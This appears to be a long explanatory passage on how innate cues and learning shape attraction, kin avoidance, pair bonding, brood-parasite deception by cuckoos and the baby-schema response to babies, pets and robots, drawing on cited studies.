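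It is less clear how far such learning shapes human attraction. *The role of conditioning, learning and dopamine in sexual behavior* (2014) reports strong effects in animals but limited research on people. In a typical human experiment, volunteers see a neutral picture before an erotic one, and researchers measure whether the neutral picture later causes arousal. The effects are usually weak. However, the volunteers are sexually experienced adults, and the rat experiments suggest that their experience should make learning harder. Some critics, including Hsu and Bailey in *The Poverty of Conditioning Explanations for Sexual Interests* (2020), think conditioning explains human sexual interests poorly.

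### Men born blind and body shape

Many studies have found that men prefer women with a low waist-to-hip ratio (waist circumference divided by hip circumference). If this preference came from a visual detector or from pictures in the media, men born blind should lack it. Johan Karremans, Willem Frankenhuis and Sander Arons tested this in the Netherlands with two mannequins of similar volume, with ratios of 0.7 and 0.84. Nineteen men born blind felt the waists and hips, 19 sighted men looked at the mannequins, and another 19 sighted men felt them while blindfolded. Dolan (2010), in *Even Men Born Blind Prefer a Low Waist to Hip Ratio*, gives each group's approximate average ratings out of ten.

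| Group | Ratio of 0.7 | Ratio of 0.84 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind from birth | 7 | 6.25 | 0.75 |
| Sighted, blindfolded | 7.5 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Sighted, looking | 8 | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Most men in every group preferred the lower ratio, so the preference can develop without sight. The larger difference among men who could see the mannequins suggests that vision may strengthen it.

The blind men could have learned the preference from other people's descriptions. *The Anatomy Of Desire* (Bergner, 2010) reports that Karremans doubted this. Both mannequins had a waist narrower than their hips, so the men would have needed to hear that a more pronounced hourglass is more attractive, which Karremans thought unlikely. But a man who has often heard people praise slim waists could choose the mannequin with the slimmer waist. Blind men surveyed for *The characteristics of sexual behavior in blind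 men in Ganzhou, China* had learned about sex mainly from other people and from audio on phones, television and radio.

Karremans and colleagues offered two other explanations. The men may have known that women usually have a lower ratio than men and judged the more typically female body more attractive, or they may have had an evolved predisposition. Bergner describes a version of the evolved explanation that resembles Cannell's proxies and Byrnes's learned predictors. Men might be born liking certain body odours that accompany a low ratio, then learn through sight or touch to associate those odours with a body shape. The mannequins had no scent, so the men would have had to learn the association beforehand. Rewarding experiences with partners could also have taught them to like a particular shape, even if no special odour was involved.

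Evidence from other cultures doesn't settle the question. In Peru, isolated Matsigenka men did not prefer low waist-to-hip ratios, while men in nearby groups with more Western contact had more Western preferences. In *Preference for Women's Body Mass and Waist-to-Hip Ratio in Tsimane' Men*, Sorokowski, Kościński and colleagues (2014) argue that earlier studies of traditional societies failed to separate body shape from body mass. When they separated the two in a study of 66 Tsimane' men in Bolivia, the men preferred heavier women, but with a ratio below the local average.

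That result is evidence that the preference is widespread, but it may not be innate, since men everywhere can learn how women's bodies differ from men's. The evolutionary explanations are also often imprecise. Bovet (2019), in *Evolutionary Theories and Men's Preferences for Women's Waist-to-Hip Ratio*, criticizes researchers for rushing to test the preference before working out exactly how it would have evolved.

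The results from the blind men count against one form of Byrnes's first hypothesis, in which everyone's preference depends on a visual detector. They fit his second hypothesis better, because the brain could also learn someone's size and shape by touch. However, the mannequin study doesn't test whether the men's brains represented the mannequin's body in place of their own.

### Growing up together as a proxy for kinship

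Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene, so natural selection should favour avoiding relatives as mates, but no sense organ detects a shared parent or grandparent. In 1891, the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that growing up together weakens sexual attraction in adulthood, which would make a shared childhood a proxy for kinship.

The best-known evidence comes from unrelated people who grew up together. In Israeli kibbutzim, children from several families lived in communal nurseries and rarely married anyone from their own nursery. Some Taiwanese families adopted a young girl and raised her alongside the son she would later marry. These couples had fewer children than other couples, and they divorced and had affairs more often.

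Both cases fit Westermarck's idea, but marriage and birth records measure attraction only indirectly. Taiwanese couples might have resented a marriage their parents had arranged in childhood, and people from the same kibbutz nursery might have avoided marrying each other because their friends would disapprove. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, also point out that these upbringings were exceptional, so they studied ordinary siblings, using questionnaires from more than 600 people.

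Lieberman and colleagues propose that the brain estimates how closely related each familiar person is, using two cues. Suppose Ana is four when her mother has a baby, Leo. Ana sees her mother caring for him as a newborn, which is a reliable sign that he is her brother. Leo cannot have seen Ana as a newborn, so his brain relies on how many years they live together while their parents look after them. In outline:

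- if a child has seen their own mother caring for the other person as a newborn, the estimate is high
- otherwise, the estimate rises with the number of years they live together during childhood.

The same estimate then increases the wish to help that person and reduces sexual attraction to them. The questionnaires measured how much people helped a sibling, how disgusting they found the thought of sex with that sibling, and how wrong they considered incest between other people.

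The results followed the predicted pattern. Among people who had not seen their mother caring for the newborn sibling, those who had lived with the sibling longer were more helpful and more averse to incest. Among people who had seen this care, helpfulness and aversion were high however long the siblings had lived together. For 128 pairs of participants and younger siblings, the correlation between seeing the mother's care and helpfulness was 0.32, and it was still 0.22 after the researchers controlled for years together. The correlation between years together and helpfulness fell from 0.24 to 0.04 when they controlled for seeing the mother's care.

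These effects are modest, since a correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variation. Only 16% of older siblings had not seen their mother with the newborn, and many of them probably came from unusual families. Lieberman and colleagues tested alternative explanations, such as family stability and religion. If these explained the results, years spent with a brother or a sister should have had similar effects on people's views of incest. Only years spent with a sibling of the opposite sex predicted disapproval, although the same-sex comparison included just 30 people.

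The number of years people had lived with a sibling predicted their reactions better than their beliefs about whether the sibling was a genetic relative, even when they believed that the sibling was adopted or a stepsibling. This is evidence against the idea that people avoid siblings because their parents and culture tell them to. Friendship could explain the helpfulness, but not why living together reduces attraction. Byrnes's friend-or-enemy setting can't explain this either, because in his account friendly feelings make attraction more likely. Kin avoidance therefore seems to need its own connection, through which the same cues increase affection and reduce desire.

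Lieberman and colleagues argue that the brain cannot learn which cues indicate kinship, because checking the answer would require already knowing who the relatives are. Byrnes makes the same point about learning in general. But Lieberman and colleagues' proposal describes what the brain calculates without explaining how neurons calculate it. "My mother is caring for a newborn" is not a simple sensory cue, because a child would first have to learn to recognise their mother, much as a chick does through imprinting, and then combine this with signs of a baby, such as its size or cry. Years spent together are easier to measure, since a circuit would only need to recognise a person and add up the time spent near them.

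Lieberman and colleagues also doubt the older idea that sexual aversion forms during a short period of early childhood. Without the cue of the mother's care, total years together predicted aversion better than the age at which the siblings began living together. Because time together is only a proxy for kinship, unrelated children who grow up together may lose sexual interest in each other, and siblings who grow up apart may never develop an aversion.

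### How prairie voles bond with one partner

Adult prairie voles, small North American rodents, usually form lasting bonds with a mate. According to *Social experience and social cohabitation with mating promote spinogenesis*, they bond after living together for about 24 hours, or after six hours if they mate. A vole then spends more time next to its partner than next to a stranger and often attacks unfamiliar voles. *Effects of oxytocin receptor agonism on acquisition and expression of pair bonding* describes mating with the partner as preferential, so the bond is not completely exclusive.

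Genes cannot specify which individual a vole will meet, but they can make mating and contact rewarding, and a learned predictor could attach that reward to one animal's smell. Opioids appear to contribute, as they do in rats. Male voles that received the opioid blocker naltrexone while living and mating with a female later preferred an unfamiliar female.

For years, drug experiments suggested that bonding also required oxytocin. Prairie voles have far more oxytocin binding in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in reward, than closely related voles that don't form such bonds. Giving females oxytocin encouraged a preference for a partner, and blocking its receptor prevented one. But in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023), Berendzen and colleagues used gene editing to create three lines of voles without the receptor. Both males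 and females still preferred their mates to strangers, and the mothers nursed many of their pups to weaning.

Oxytocin still affects how a bond develops. Voles without its receptor take longer to prefer their partner and are friendlier to strangers. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens as voles met a partner and bonded. Females without the receptor spent less time with an unfamiliar male and showed a weaker response when they sniffed his rear. After bonding, their responses to their partner resembled those of normal females. Males without the receptor, by contrast, investigated new females more than normal males did and never struck them.

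The drug and gene experiments may have given different results because a vole that never had the receptor can develop other ways of forming a bond, whereas a drug suddenly blocks a system an adult already relies on. One such way may involve vasopressin, a related hormone. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes experiments in which blocking a vasopressin receptor before mating prevented males from forming a partner preference or attacking strangers.

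A learned reward for one partner would not by itself make a vole reject others. Voles without the oxytocin receptor treat strangers mildly, which suggests that attachment and rejection depend on partly separate mechanisms. Byrnes's predictor could identify the partner for both mechanisms, but innate circuits would still have to determine how the vole treats other voles.

### Which parts of human attraction have a known cue

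| Part of attraction | Likely cue | Evidence in people |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual pleasure | Touch | Nerves carry the signal along fixed routes |
| Avoidance of siblings | The mother's care of a newborn, and years together | Questionnaires support both cues, but nobody has found the circuit |
| Body shape | Sight, touch or smell | Many studies find the preference, but its origin is uncertain |
| Status | Arousal while attending to the person | Mostly stereotypes and anecdotes |
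| Attachment to one partner | Sexual reward and contact with a familiar person | Plausible, but the detailed evidence comes from voles |
| Attraction to men, women or both | Unknown | No cue established |

The largest gap is in the last row. Sexual reward could teach someone to prefer a certain perfume or hairstyle, but many people know which sex attracts them before they have had any sexual experience with another person, so something must direct their attraction earlier. Voices, body shapes and smells are possible cues, and Byrnes tentatively suggested that height explains why women are attracted to men. But height could not explain why most men are attracted to women, who are usually shorter, so at least one other cue must be involved.

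## Exaggerated stimuli and brood parasites

Studying what an animal mistakes for the real thing can reveal which cues it responds to. A gull chick normally sees its parent's beak, head and movements together, so its reaction to the parent doesn't show which of them matters. Researchers can test these features separately with physical models. If chicks respond just as well to a beak without a head, their recognition circuit does not need the head. If they respond more strongly to a model that looks like no real parent, the circuit probably measures a simple quality such as redness, with no upper limit. Biologists call such a model a supernormal stimulus, an exaggerated cue that triggers an innate response more strongly than the natural object does.

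### What gull chicks peck at

Herring gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red patch on their parent's yellow beak. In 1950, the biologists Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near its tip than at a model of a gull's head.

A simple circuit could produce this result. Suppose it adds scores for redness, thinness and contrast, each between 0 and 1. A beak might score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, for a total of 1.5, while a grass stem scores 0, 0.9 and 0.1, for a total of 1. The rod might score 0.9 on each quality, for a total of 2.7. The circuit would respond more strongly to the beak than to the stem, and most strongly to the rod. Natural selection would have favored an upper limit only if such objects had turned up in nests and misled chicks.

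It is less clear that the rod was an exaggerated parent. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it matched the beak as a newly hatched chick would see it from the bottom of the nest, but later experiments did little to support this idea. They found some evidence that chicks also prefer food that is red, thin or striped, so the rod may have attracted them partly because it resembled food. The effect also varies between species. When Hailman tested laughing gulls in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, a very long, thin beak had no clear advantage over a normal one.

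Tinbergen's more famous experiments, from 1947, compared patches of different colours. In the original results, chicks pecked more at black than at red, although textbooks report that they pecked most at red. Tinbergen blamed the procedure, because the chicks had seen the red-patched model more often than the others and might have grown used to it. He ran a follow-up comparison, used it to adjust the figures, and later presented the adjusted figures without explaining where they came from. A *Nature* news report quoted in Talpa's *The red spot* compared the study to an anecdote that became more legendary with each retelling.

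The biologist Carel ten Cate documented these changes and considered whether Tinbergen's expectations had influenced them. *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), by ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, repeated the experiment and confirmed the preference for red. The correction therefore affects our trust in the original figures more than the conclusion, and it does not concern the striped rod.

### A cuckoo that sounds like a brood

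Brood parasites are birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the hosts to raise the young. A newly hatched common cuckoo pushes the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest. Reed warbler hosts then bring the lone cuckoo about as much food as they would bring four chicks of their own.

Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble (1998) tested whether the cuckoo's size explained this by replacing warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick about as big as a cuckoo chick. The warbler parents brought these chicks only about as much food as they would bring one young warbler. The cuckoo chick calls faster than either.

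| Caller | Calls per second |
|---|---|
| One reed warbler chick | 0.3 |
| One blackbird or thrush chick | About 1 |
| A whole reed warbler brood | About 3.6 |
| One cuckoo chick | 5.6 |

The researchers then placed a loudspeaker beside the lone blackbird or thrush. When the speaker played the calls of a cuckoo chick or a brood of warblers, the parents fed the chick as often as they would feed a cuckoo. Playing the calls of a single warbler chick next to natural broods did not increase feeding, so extra noise alone was not enough.

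Parents also respond to the sight of open mouths, or gapes. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation*, studied how the cuckoo exploits the warblers' begging signals. A cuckoo has only one gape, and it makes up for the missing ones with rapid calls.

The cuckoo's call is more effective than the call of one warbler chick, but the parents feed the cuckoo no more than they would feed a full brood. The call therefore seems to be a good imitation of several chicks. Although researchers often describe it as supernormal, it need not push the parents beyond their normal response to have this effect.

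The Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo chick imitates extra mouths instead. *Horsfield's Hawk-Cuckoo Nestlings Simulate Multiple Gapes for Begging* (Tanaka and Ueda, 2005) describes how the chick shows its foster parents a patch of wing skin the same colour as its gape. When the researchers painted the patches black, the chicks received less food, according to Live Science's *Murder and Deceit*. The patches don't look much like mouths to people, but the nest is fairly dark, and the parents' circuits may respond to little more than colour and movement.

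There is less evidence that a cuckoo's brightly coloured mouth is itself supernormal. Tanaka, Morimoto and colleagues (2011) note in *Rethinking visual supernormal stimuli in cuckoos* that this idea lost favour because experiments had not supported it, but that those experiments had ignored how birds see colour.

A young warbler could in principle call as fast as a cuckoo, but it would gain less. Suppose calling faster uses as much energy as two insects provide and makes the parents bring four more insects. A lone cuckoo eats all four and gains two insects' worth of energy, while a warbler chick that shares them equally with three siblings eats one and loses one insect's worth. Call rate can therefore remain a useful guide to how much food a warbler brood needs, even though a cuckoo can exploit it.

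### A call that reduced feeding

Exaggerated calls do not work on every bird. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, played recordings beside barn swallow nests in north-eastern China. Cuckoos there mainly use Oriental reed warblers as hosts and rarely use swallows. Each recording played for an hour while a camera filmed the parents. The researchers expected cuckoo calls to increase feeding.

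Male swallows instead fed their young less often when they heard cuckoos than when they heard swallow chicks or no recording. Females also fed less when they heard cuckoos raised by reed warblers, but not when they heard a cuckoo raised by swallows. The recording of the swallow-raised cuckoo was of a single chick and was made on a mobile phone, so it is weak evidence about swallow-raised cuckoos in general. The cuckoo recordings were slightly quieter than the swallow recording, but this cannot easily explain why males fed less than they did with no recording.

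Other species do respond as expected. Tian and colleagues cite experiments in which cuckoo calls increased feeding by red-winged blackbirds, and calls of the shiny cowbird, another brood parasite, increased feeding by house wrens and great tits. Great tits are not hosts of the cowbird, so a history with it can't explain their response. Whether a stimulus is supernormal therefore depends on the species receiving it, and researchers have to measure the response.

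### How hosts learn their own eggs

Many hosts that will feed a cuckoo chick are good at removing cuckoo eggs. They appear to learn a template, or stored pattern, from the eggs they see in their own nests and to compare each egg against it.

Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995), in *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution*, tested this with great reed warblers in Japan. The birds rejected 48 of 78 cuckoo eggs and 31 of 33 warbler eggs painted dark brown, so nearly all of them could reject an egg that looked different enough. The researchers then replaced every egg soon after the female laid it, so she had little chance to see her own. They compared early breeders with mid-season breeders, which were younger on average.

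| Brown eggs in the nest | Early breeders that rejected them | Mid-season breeders that rejected them |
|---|---|---|
| One, after the female had seen her own eggs | 19 of 19 | 12 of 13 |
| The whole clutch | 18 of 19 | 10 of 17 |

The older birds probably remembered their eggs from earlier years. Four early breeders accepted a full brown clutch, but after the researchers returned one original egg, three of them threw out all the brown ones within 36 hours. Only one of eight mid-season breeders did the same, and it took 72 hours. This is good evidence for learning, but not for simple imprinting, because the young birds that had accepted brown eggs also accepted their own when they got one back. These young birds may have glimpsed their eggs before the exchange, or they may have an innate preference for learning eggs of roughly the right kind.

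A bird that rejects eggs too readily will sometimes throw out one of its own, especially if its eggs vary in colour. In a simplified version of Lotem and colleagues' cost–benefit model, *p* is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, *e* is the chance of rejecting the wrong egg and *X* is the number of eggs in a normal clutch. A bird that accepts every egg gets an average payoff of (1 − *p*)*X*, because an accepted cuckoo destroys the brood. If a parasitised bird correctly removes the cuckoo egg, it keeps *X* − 1 eggs, since the adult cuckoo usually takes one. An unparasitised bird loses one egg when it makes a mistake. Rejection then pays only if

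*e* < *p*(*X* − 1) / [*p*(*X* − 1) + 1 − *p*]

If a host lays five eggs and cuckoos are in 20% of nests, rejecting odd eggs is better than accepting them as long as mistakes occur in fewer than half of nests. If cuckoos are in only 2% of nests, the limit falls to about 8%. A young bird that doesn't yet know how much its eggs vary may do better by accepting an odd one.

### Why learning chicks can be worse than learning nothing

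A parent bird can learn to accept its own eggs because even a parasitised first clutch usually contains some of them. But a common cuckoo removes all the host's own young before the parent could learn what its chicks look like. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Soap opera in the marsh*, the biologist Arnon Lotem attributed most hosts' failure to recognise cuckoo chicks to the great harm of imprinting on the wrong chick.

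Suppose a bird breeds three times, an undisturbed brood produces four young, and cuckoos take over one brood in five. A parent that accepts every chick raises an average of 3 × 0.8 × 4 = 9.6 young. Another parent learns what its chicks look like from its first brood and afterwards rejects any chick that looks different. Rejecting a cuckoo cannot bring back the lost brood, but it might save the parent enough time and energy to raise one more chick.

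- If the first brood is its own, the parent raises four chicks, followed by an average of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 from each later brood. Its total is 10.8.
- If the first brood is a cuckoo, the parent raises none of its own. It then rejects its own young for the rest of its life, so its total is 0.

The average is 0.8 × 10.8 = 8.64, about one chick fewer than for the parent that never learned.

More cuckoos would not make learning worthwhile. If *p* is the chance that a brood contains a cuckoo, *V* is the number of young in an undisturbed brood and *b* is the benefit of rejecting a cuckoo, learning changes the average result of each later brood by *p*(1 − *p*)(*b* − *V*). The learner loses a whole brood if the first brood has a cuckoo and the later one does not, and it gains only *b* in the reverse case, which is equally likely. Learning from the first brood is therefore worthwhile only if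 rejecting a cuckoo is worth more than an entire brood, which is unlikely when the host's own young in the parasitized brood are already dead.

The argument is weaker for hosts of parasites such as cowbirds, which can leave the host's chicks alive in the nest. A parent could then see its own chicks even in a parasitised brood, and rejecting the parasite might save them. In models, learning still benefits the host only when parasitism is common, broods are large and few host chicks survive alongside the parasite.

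### Coots learn from the first chicks to hatch

American coots lay some of their eggs in other coots' nests, so a parent has to distinguish its own chicks from others of the same species. Shizuka and Lyon (2010), in *Coots Use Hatch Order to Learn to Recognize and Reject Conspecific Brood Parasitic Chicks*, found that parents use the first chicks to hatch as the standard for recognizing their own.

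The researchers moved eggs that were about to hatch into incubators and returned the tagged chicks in a chosen order. Some parents received their own chicks on the first day, and others received unrelated ones. The researchers then added chicks in pairs, each with one of the parents' own chicks and one sibling of the unrelated chicks. Parents favoured the first chicks and their siblings. If the first chicks were unrelated, parents drove away their own young, the kind of mistake Lotem's argument predicts. The siblings had not been in the nest on the first day, so parents must have used some family resemblance, though the researchers did not know whether it was in smell, voice or appearance.

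Hatching order is usually reliable because coots that lay in other coots' nests choose nests that already contain eggs, so the host's first eggs hatch earlier. Cuckoo and cowbird chicks tend to hatch before the host's own, so a host that used the coots' rule would choose the parasite. Recognition is also more valuable to a coot. In a typical year about half the chicks in a brood starve, so if a foreign chick survives, one of the parents' own is likely to die.

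Coots also learn a new template every year. This limits a mistake to one season, but according to the models in *How to learn to recognize conspecific brood parasitic offspring* (2020), differences in breeding success don't fully explain why coots do this.

### When a fixed cue is better than learning

Noh, Gloag and Langmore, in *True recognition of nestlings by hosts selects for mimetic cuckoo chicks*, found that large-billed gerygones, small songbirds that host the little bronze-cuckoo, recognise hatchlings partly by the number of down feathers. The birds also take into account whether they saw an adult cuckoo at the nest during laying. Noh and colleagues infer that the template is largely innate, because a bird that learned it from its first brood would run too great a risk of learning from the wrong chick. This is reasonable, but coots can learn a template in safer ways, so raising gerygones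 without normal experience of chicks would be a better test.

Parasites can evolve to match an innate template. Little bronze-cuckoo chicks, for example, now closely resemble the gerygones' own young. Parasites can also evolve to match learned templates. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* presents a model based on experiments with American robins. In the model, more learning made hosts more discriminating and led parasites to evolve better copies of the hosts' eggs.

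| Conditions | What selection should favour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A simple cue stays the same over generations and rarely misleads | A fixed proxy | A gull chick's response to a red patch |
| The right appearance varies, but correct examples are reliably present at a certain time | A learned template | A coot's first chicks |
| Correct examples are unreliable, and a mistake costs more than accepting a parasite | No rejection | A reed warbler feeding a cuckoo |

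These conditions also apply to learned predictors. A coot's genes don't have to specify what its chicks look like, as long as they specify when the parent learns. If human infants learn whose approval matters in a similar way, the people around them have to be suitable examples. A predictor trained by an innate cue that is usually wrong during training would be worse than no predictor.

### Junk food and pornography

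People may overeat junk food or spend hours watching pornography because both are cheap, varied and always available, rather than because they respond more strongly to an exaggerated cue than to a natural one. So these habits alone don't show that junk food and pornography are supernormal stimuli, though popular writers often call them that.

To support the claim, researchers would have to identify the cue, measure its natural range, and show that the response keeps rising when they vary only that cue beyond the range. They would also need to test people with little experience of the exaggerated version, because learning can produce the same pattern. An animal that receives food for pecking at one colour but not a similar one may later peck most at a third colour, even further from the unrewarded one. This effect, called peak shift, requires no innate preference for the third colour.

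Junk food is the stronger candidate because sweetness has its own sensors and an innate reward. Honey is also extremely sweet, so sweetness alone doesn't put most junk food outside the natural range, but a combination of sugar, fat and salt might. Researchers could test whether people want that combination more than equally available natural foods with similar calories. If people don't, overeating is closer to the case of the caribou, whose normal response to an ordinary cue no longer suits their surroundings.

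The claim about pornography is harder to support, because nobody has established which visual cues innately cause sexual attraction in people. An ordinary picture of an attractive person may work as a model beak does, by resembling the real thing, and be no more effective than the real thing. Body shape offers a possible test. The Tsimane' men mentioned earlier preferred a waist-to-hip ratio below the local average, but that is not evidence of a supernormal response. Researchers would have to show that attraction keeps increasing for ratios lower than those of real women, and that the men had not learned this preference from pictures.

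## Baby faces, pets, cartoons and robots

Many people who have never looked after a baby find babies cute, and many feel something similar about a puppy or a cartoon mouse. In 1943, Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain physical features, which he called the *Kindchenschema* (baby schema), trigger an innate wish to care for whoever has them. If he was right, genes link a visual pattern to a motive. Researchers can test this idea with altered pictures, much as Tinbergen tested gull chicks with model beaks.

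*Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) translates Lorenz's original list of infant features, which includes a head that is large for the body, a domed forehead, large eyes below the middle of the skull, short thick limbs, a rounded body, soft springy skin and chubby cheeks. Lorenz later added clumsy movement. Many researchers also list a small nose and mouth, which Lorenz did not mention, and most have studied only the face.

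Lorenz's well-known drawing shows a child, a jerboa, a Pekingese and a robin beside a man, a hare, a hound and a golden oriole. All the animals are adults, so Lorenz's claim was about shape rather than age. He expected young animals to be cute only if they had enough of the right features. He based this claim on his own impressions and took no measurements.

### Altered photographs

In *Baby Schema in Infant Faces Induces Cuteness Perception and Motivation for Caretaking* (2009), Glocker, Langleben and colleagues altered photographs of 17 babies in two ways. One version had a wider face, a higher forehead, larger eyes, and a smaller nose and mouth. The other had the opposite changes. Sixty-two students rated how cute each face was, and 44 others rated how much they would like to take care of the baby.

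The students found the more babyish versions cuter than the originals, and the originals cuter than the less babyish versions. Men and women gave similar cuteness ratings, but women wanted to care for the most babyish faces more than for the originals, while men showed no reliable difference. Seeing that a baby is cute and wanting to look after it are therefore partly separate.

The researchers kept each feature within the normal range, but the combination was unusual. They scored each face by the average difference, in standard deviations, between its six measurements and those of ordinary babies. The original faces averaged 0, with a spread of 0.3, because most babies have some features that are more babyish than average and others that are less so. The most babyish versions averaged 1.0, more than three times that spread above the originals. These faces may have worked as mild supernormal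 stimuli.

Rating a baby's face on a screen is also very different from caring for a baby. Kawaguchi and Waller cite studies in which mothers were more affectionate and playful with more attractive babies, and in which premature babies whom nurses found more attractive did better. However, healthier babies may simply look more attractive.

### Responses in the brain

The evidence that babyish features activate reward areas is weaker than the evidence from ratings. In *Baby schema modulates the brain reward system in nulliparous women* (2009), Glocker and colleagues scanned 16 childless women as they looked at the altered faces. The nucleus accumbens responded more to the most babyish versions than to either of the other two kinds.

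In *Oxytocin reduces neural activation in response to infant faces*, Bos, Spencer and Montoya (2018) used a very similar task with 23 childless women. The women's average cuteness ratings for the three versions were 1.44, 1.90 and 2.01 on a scale from 1 to 3. But the nucleus accumbens showed no significant response to the faces, and the amygdala responded more to the least cute faces than to the cutest. Bos and colleagues suggested that some of the brain activity reflected how noticeable or unusual a face was. Kawaguchi and Waller cite two studies of mothers that found no effect of babyish features on brain activity.

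Kringelbach, Lehtonen and colleagues (2008), in *A Specific and Rapid Neural Signature for Parental Instinct*, compared baby faces with adult faces instead. They measured the magnetic fields that brain activity produces while 12 people watched for a colour change in the centre of a screen. Unfamiliar baby and adult faces, matched for emotional expression and attractiveness, also appeared but were irrelevant to the task.

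About 130 milliseconds after a baby's face appeared, activity increased in the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps judge value. Adult faces did not produce this increase. In the fusiform face area, responses to babies and adults differed only after about 165 milliseconds. The result was the same without the three participants who were parents, though that left only nine people.

The response is probably too fast to depend on conscious thought, but it isn't necessarily innate. The face area was already active at around 100 milliseconds, so the orbitofrontal cortex could have been using features the visual cortex had learned. Kringelbach and colleagues say they don't know how much of the response is learned.

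Sound can produce a similarly fast response. *Evidence for a Caregiving Instinct* found that the brains of people without children distinguished babies' cries from adults' cries within 100 to 200 milliseconds. A cry, or the feel of soft skin, which is on Lorenz's list, could also reach the innate circuits of someone born blind, so a motive to care for babies need not depend on seeing their faces.

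### Children, parents and cultures

Young children respond to babyish features long before they could look after a baby. Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues (2014), in *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception*, showed children aged 3 to 6 altered faces of people, dogs and cats. According to Kawaguchi and Waller, the alterations affected both how cute the children rated the faces and where they looked. In another study, preschool children judged cuteness very similarly to adults.

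But a 3-year-old has already seen many babies, toys and cartoons. Evidence from younger children supports an innate preference less, since infants aged 3.5 and 6 months looked longer at adults than at other infants. One study found a preference for babies over adults at ages 7 to 10, while another found it only at 13 or 14 in girls and two years later in boys. An innate wish to care for babies could still mature late.

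Experience as a parent seems to change the response, but not in a consistent direction. In *Creation and Validation of the Japanese Cute Infant Face (JCIF) Dataset*, Japanese parents were better than non-parents at picking the cuter of two altered faces, and younger men did worst. In *Mothers’ neural responses to infant faces*, mothers rated normal and exaggerated faces as equally cute and were equally willing to care for babies with either kind of face. They gave lower ratings only to the least babyish faces, so mothers may need less exaggeration before they respond fully.

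Evidence across cultures is limited. *Preference for Cute Infants Does Not Depend on Their Ethnicity or Species* reports that people preferred cuter babies, whether African or Caucasian, and cuter puppies when making hypothetical decisions about adoption and gifts. Other researchers disagree about whether babies of an observer's own race attract more attention. People in Japan, the Netherlands and the United States all grow up with dolls and cartoons, so a comparison with people who have seen few of either would be more informative.

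Other primates provide better evidence that the sight of an infant can be innately rewarding. Kawaguchi and Waller describe marmosets that learned to press a lever to see a model of a newborn marmoset. A 1966 study reported that pictures of infants were rewarding to young rhesus macaques raised in isolation. But the cue may differ between species. Chimpanzees judge age more by an infant's distinctive facial colouring than by the shape of its face, and they looked at pictures for less time when the colour was removed. None of these experiments tested the proportions that people find cute.

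### Why newborns look less cute

Brock University's *Are newborns ugly?* (2018) describes a study by Prarthana Franklin, Tony Volk and Irisa Wong in which 142 people rated photographs of 18 babies taken soon after birth, at three months and at six months. They rated the newborns least attractive and the six-month-olds most attractive. If cuteness had evolved to bring the most care to the babies who need it most, we would expect newborns to be the cutest.

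Other studies have produced conflicting results. *The impact of facial abnormalities and their spatial position* cites evidence that cuteness ratings rise between 3 and 11 months, while *In the mind of the beholder* cites studies in which younger babies seemed cuter. These studies may have compared different ages, and cuteness could rise for several months before it falls.

One possible explanation is that the cue is crude. A newborn may have a large head but narrow eyes and thin cheeks, so a detector that adds up babyish features would respond less to a newborn than to a baby a few months older. Parents may also have evolved to delay part of their investment until a baby seemed likely to survive. Kawaguchi and Waller cite an estimate that, during much of recorded history, about a quarter of babies died in their first year. Learning is a third possibility, because people usually see more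 babies several months old than newborns, in public and in advertisements.

Strangers' ratings are also weak evidence of how parents feel. A newborn's mother has other reasons to respond, including the baby's cries, its touch and the hormonal changes of birth. An unrelated adult who could help relies more on the baby's appearance, so a later peak might be less of a problem than it first seems.

### Pets, toys and robots

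People seem to judge the cuteness of babies and puppies partly in the same way. After looking at a series of cute babies, people find the next baby less cute, much as a grey square looks darker after a white one. *Sweet Puppies and Cute Babies* found that people also judged babies differently after looking at cute puppies.

The shared pattern seems closer to a human baby than to the young of each species. Borgi and colleagues measured eye width as a proportion of face width in unaltered pictures.

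| Species | Young | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Cats | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Dogs | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Giving a cat wider eyes therefore makes it more like a human baby but less like a kitten. Children still looked longer at cats with the full set of human babyish features. The experiment changed several features together, so it doesn't show that the eyes were responsible. Other researchers measured the same features in Barbary macaques and found that the more babyish monkeys did not seem cuter or younger to people.

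Breeders and designers can exploit the response without knowing about Lorenz's list. If buyers prefer rounder faces, breeders will produce more round-faced dogs and toy makers will keep making the bears that sell. *That brachycephalic look* discusses the infant-like appearance of short-muzzled dogs and reports that youthful proportions can make even cartoon drawings of objects seem cuter. Stephen Jay Gould described in 1979 how Mickey Mouse had become more babylike over the years. Glocker and colleagues suggest that activity in reward areas may help explain the appeal of teddy bears and the Volkswagen Beetle, though they did not test either.

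Researchers have also studied how babyish features affect how cute and trustworthy robots' faces seem. *Baby-schema-related cues shape moral expectations about decision-makers*, from October 2026, extends this research to AI avatars and to names that people associate with babies. An innate detector for facial proportions might respond to an avatar with big eyes, but it could not respond to a written name. If a name seems cute for the same reason as a face, a learned concept must be involved.

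### Dogs' raised eyebrows

Dogs can make their eyes look larger by raising their inner eyebrows. One study found that shelter dogs were adopted faster if they did this more often. Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019) later proposed, in *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, that human preferences had produced the muscle that makes this movement. They dissected six dogs and four wolves and found a distinct muscle in the dogs, but usually only a few fibres or a tendon in the wolves.

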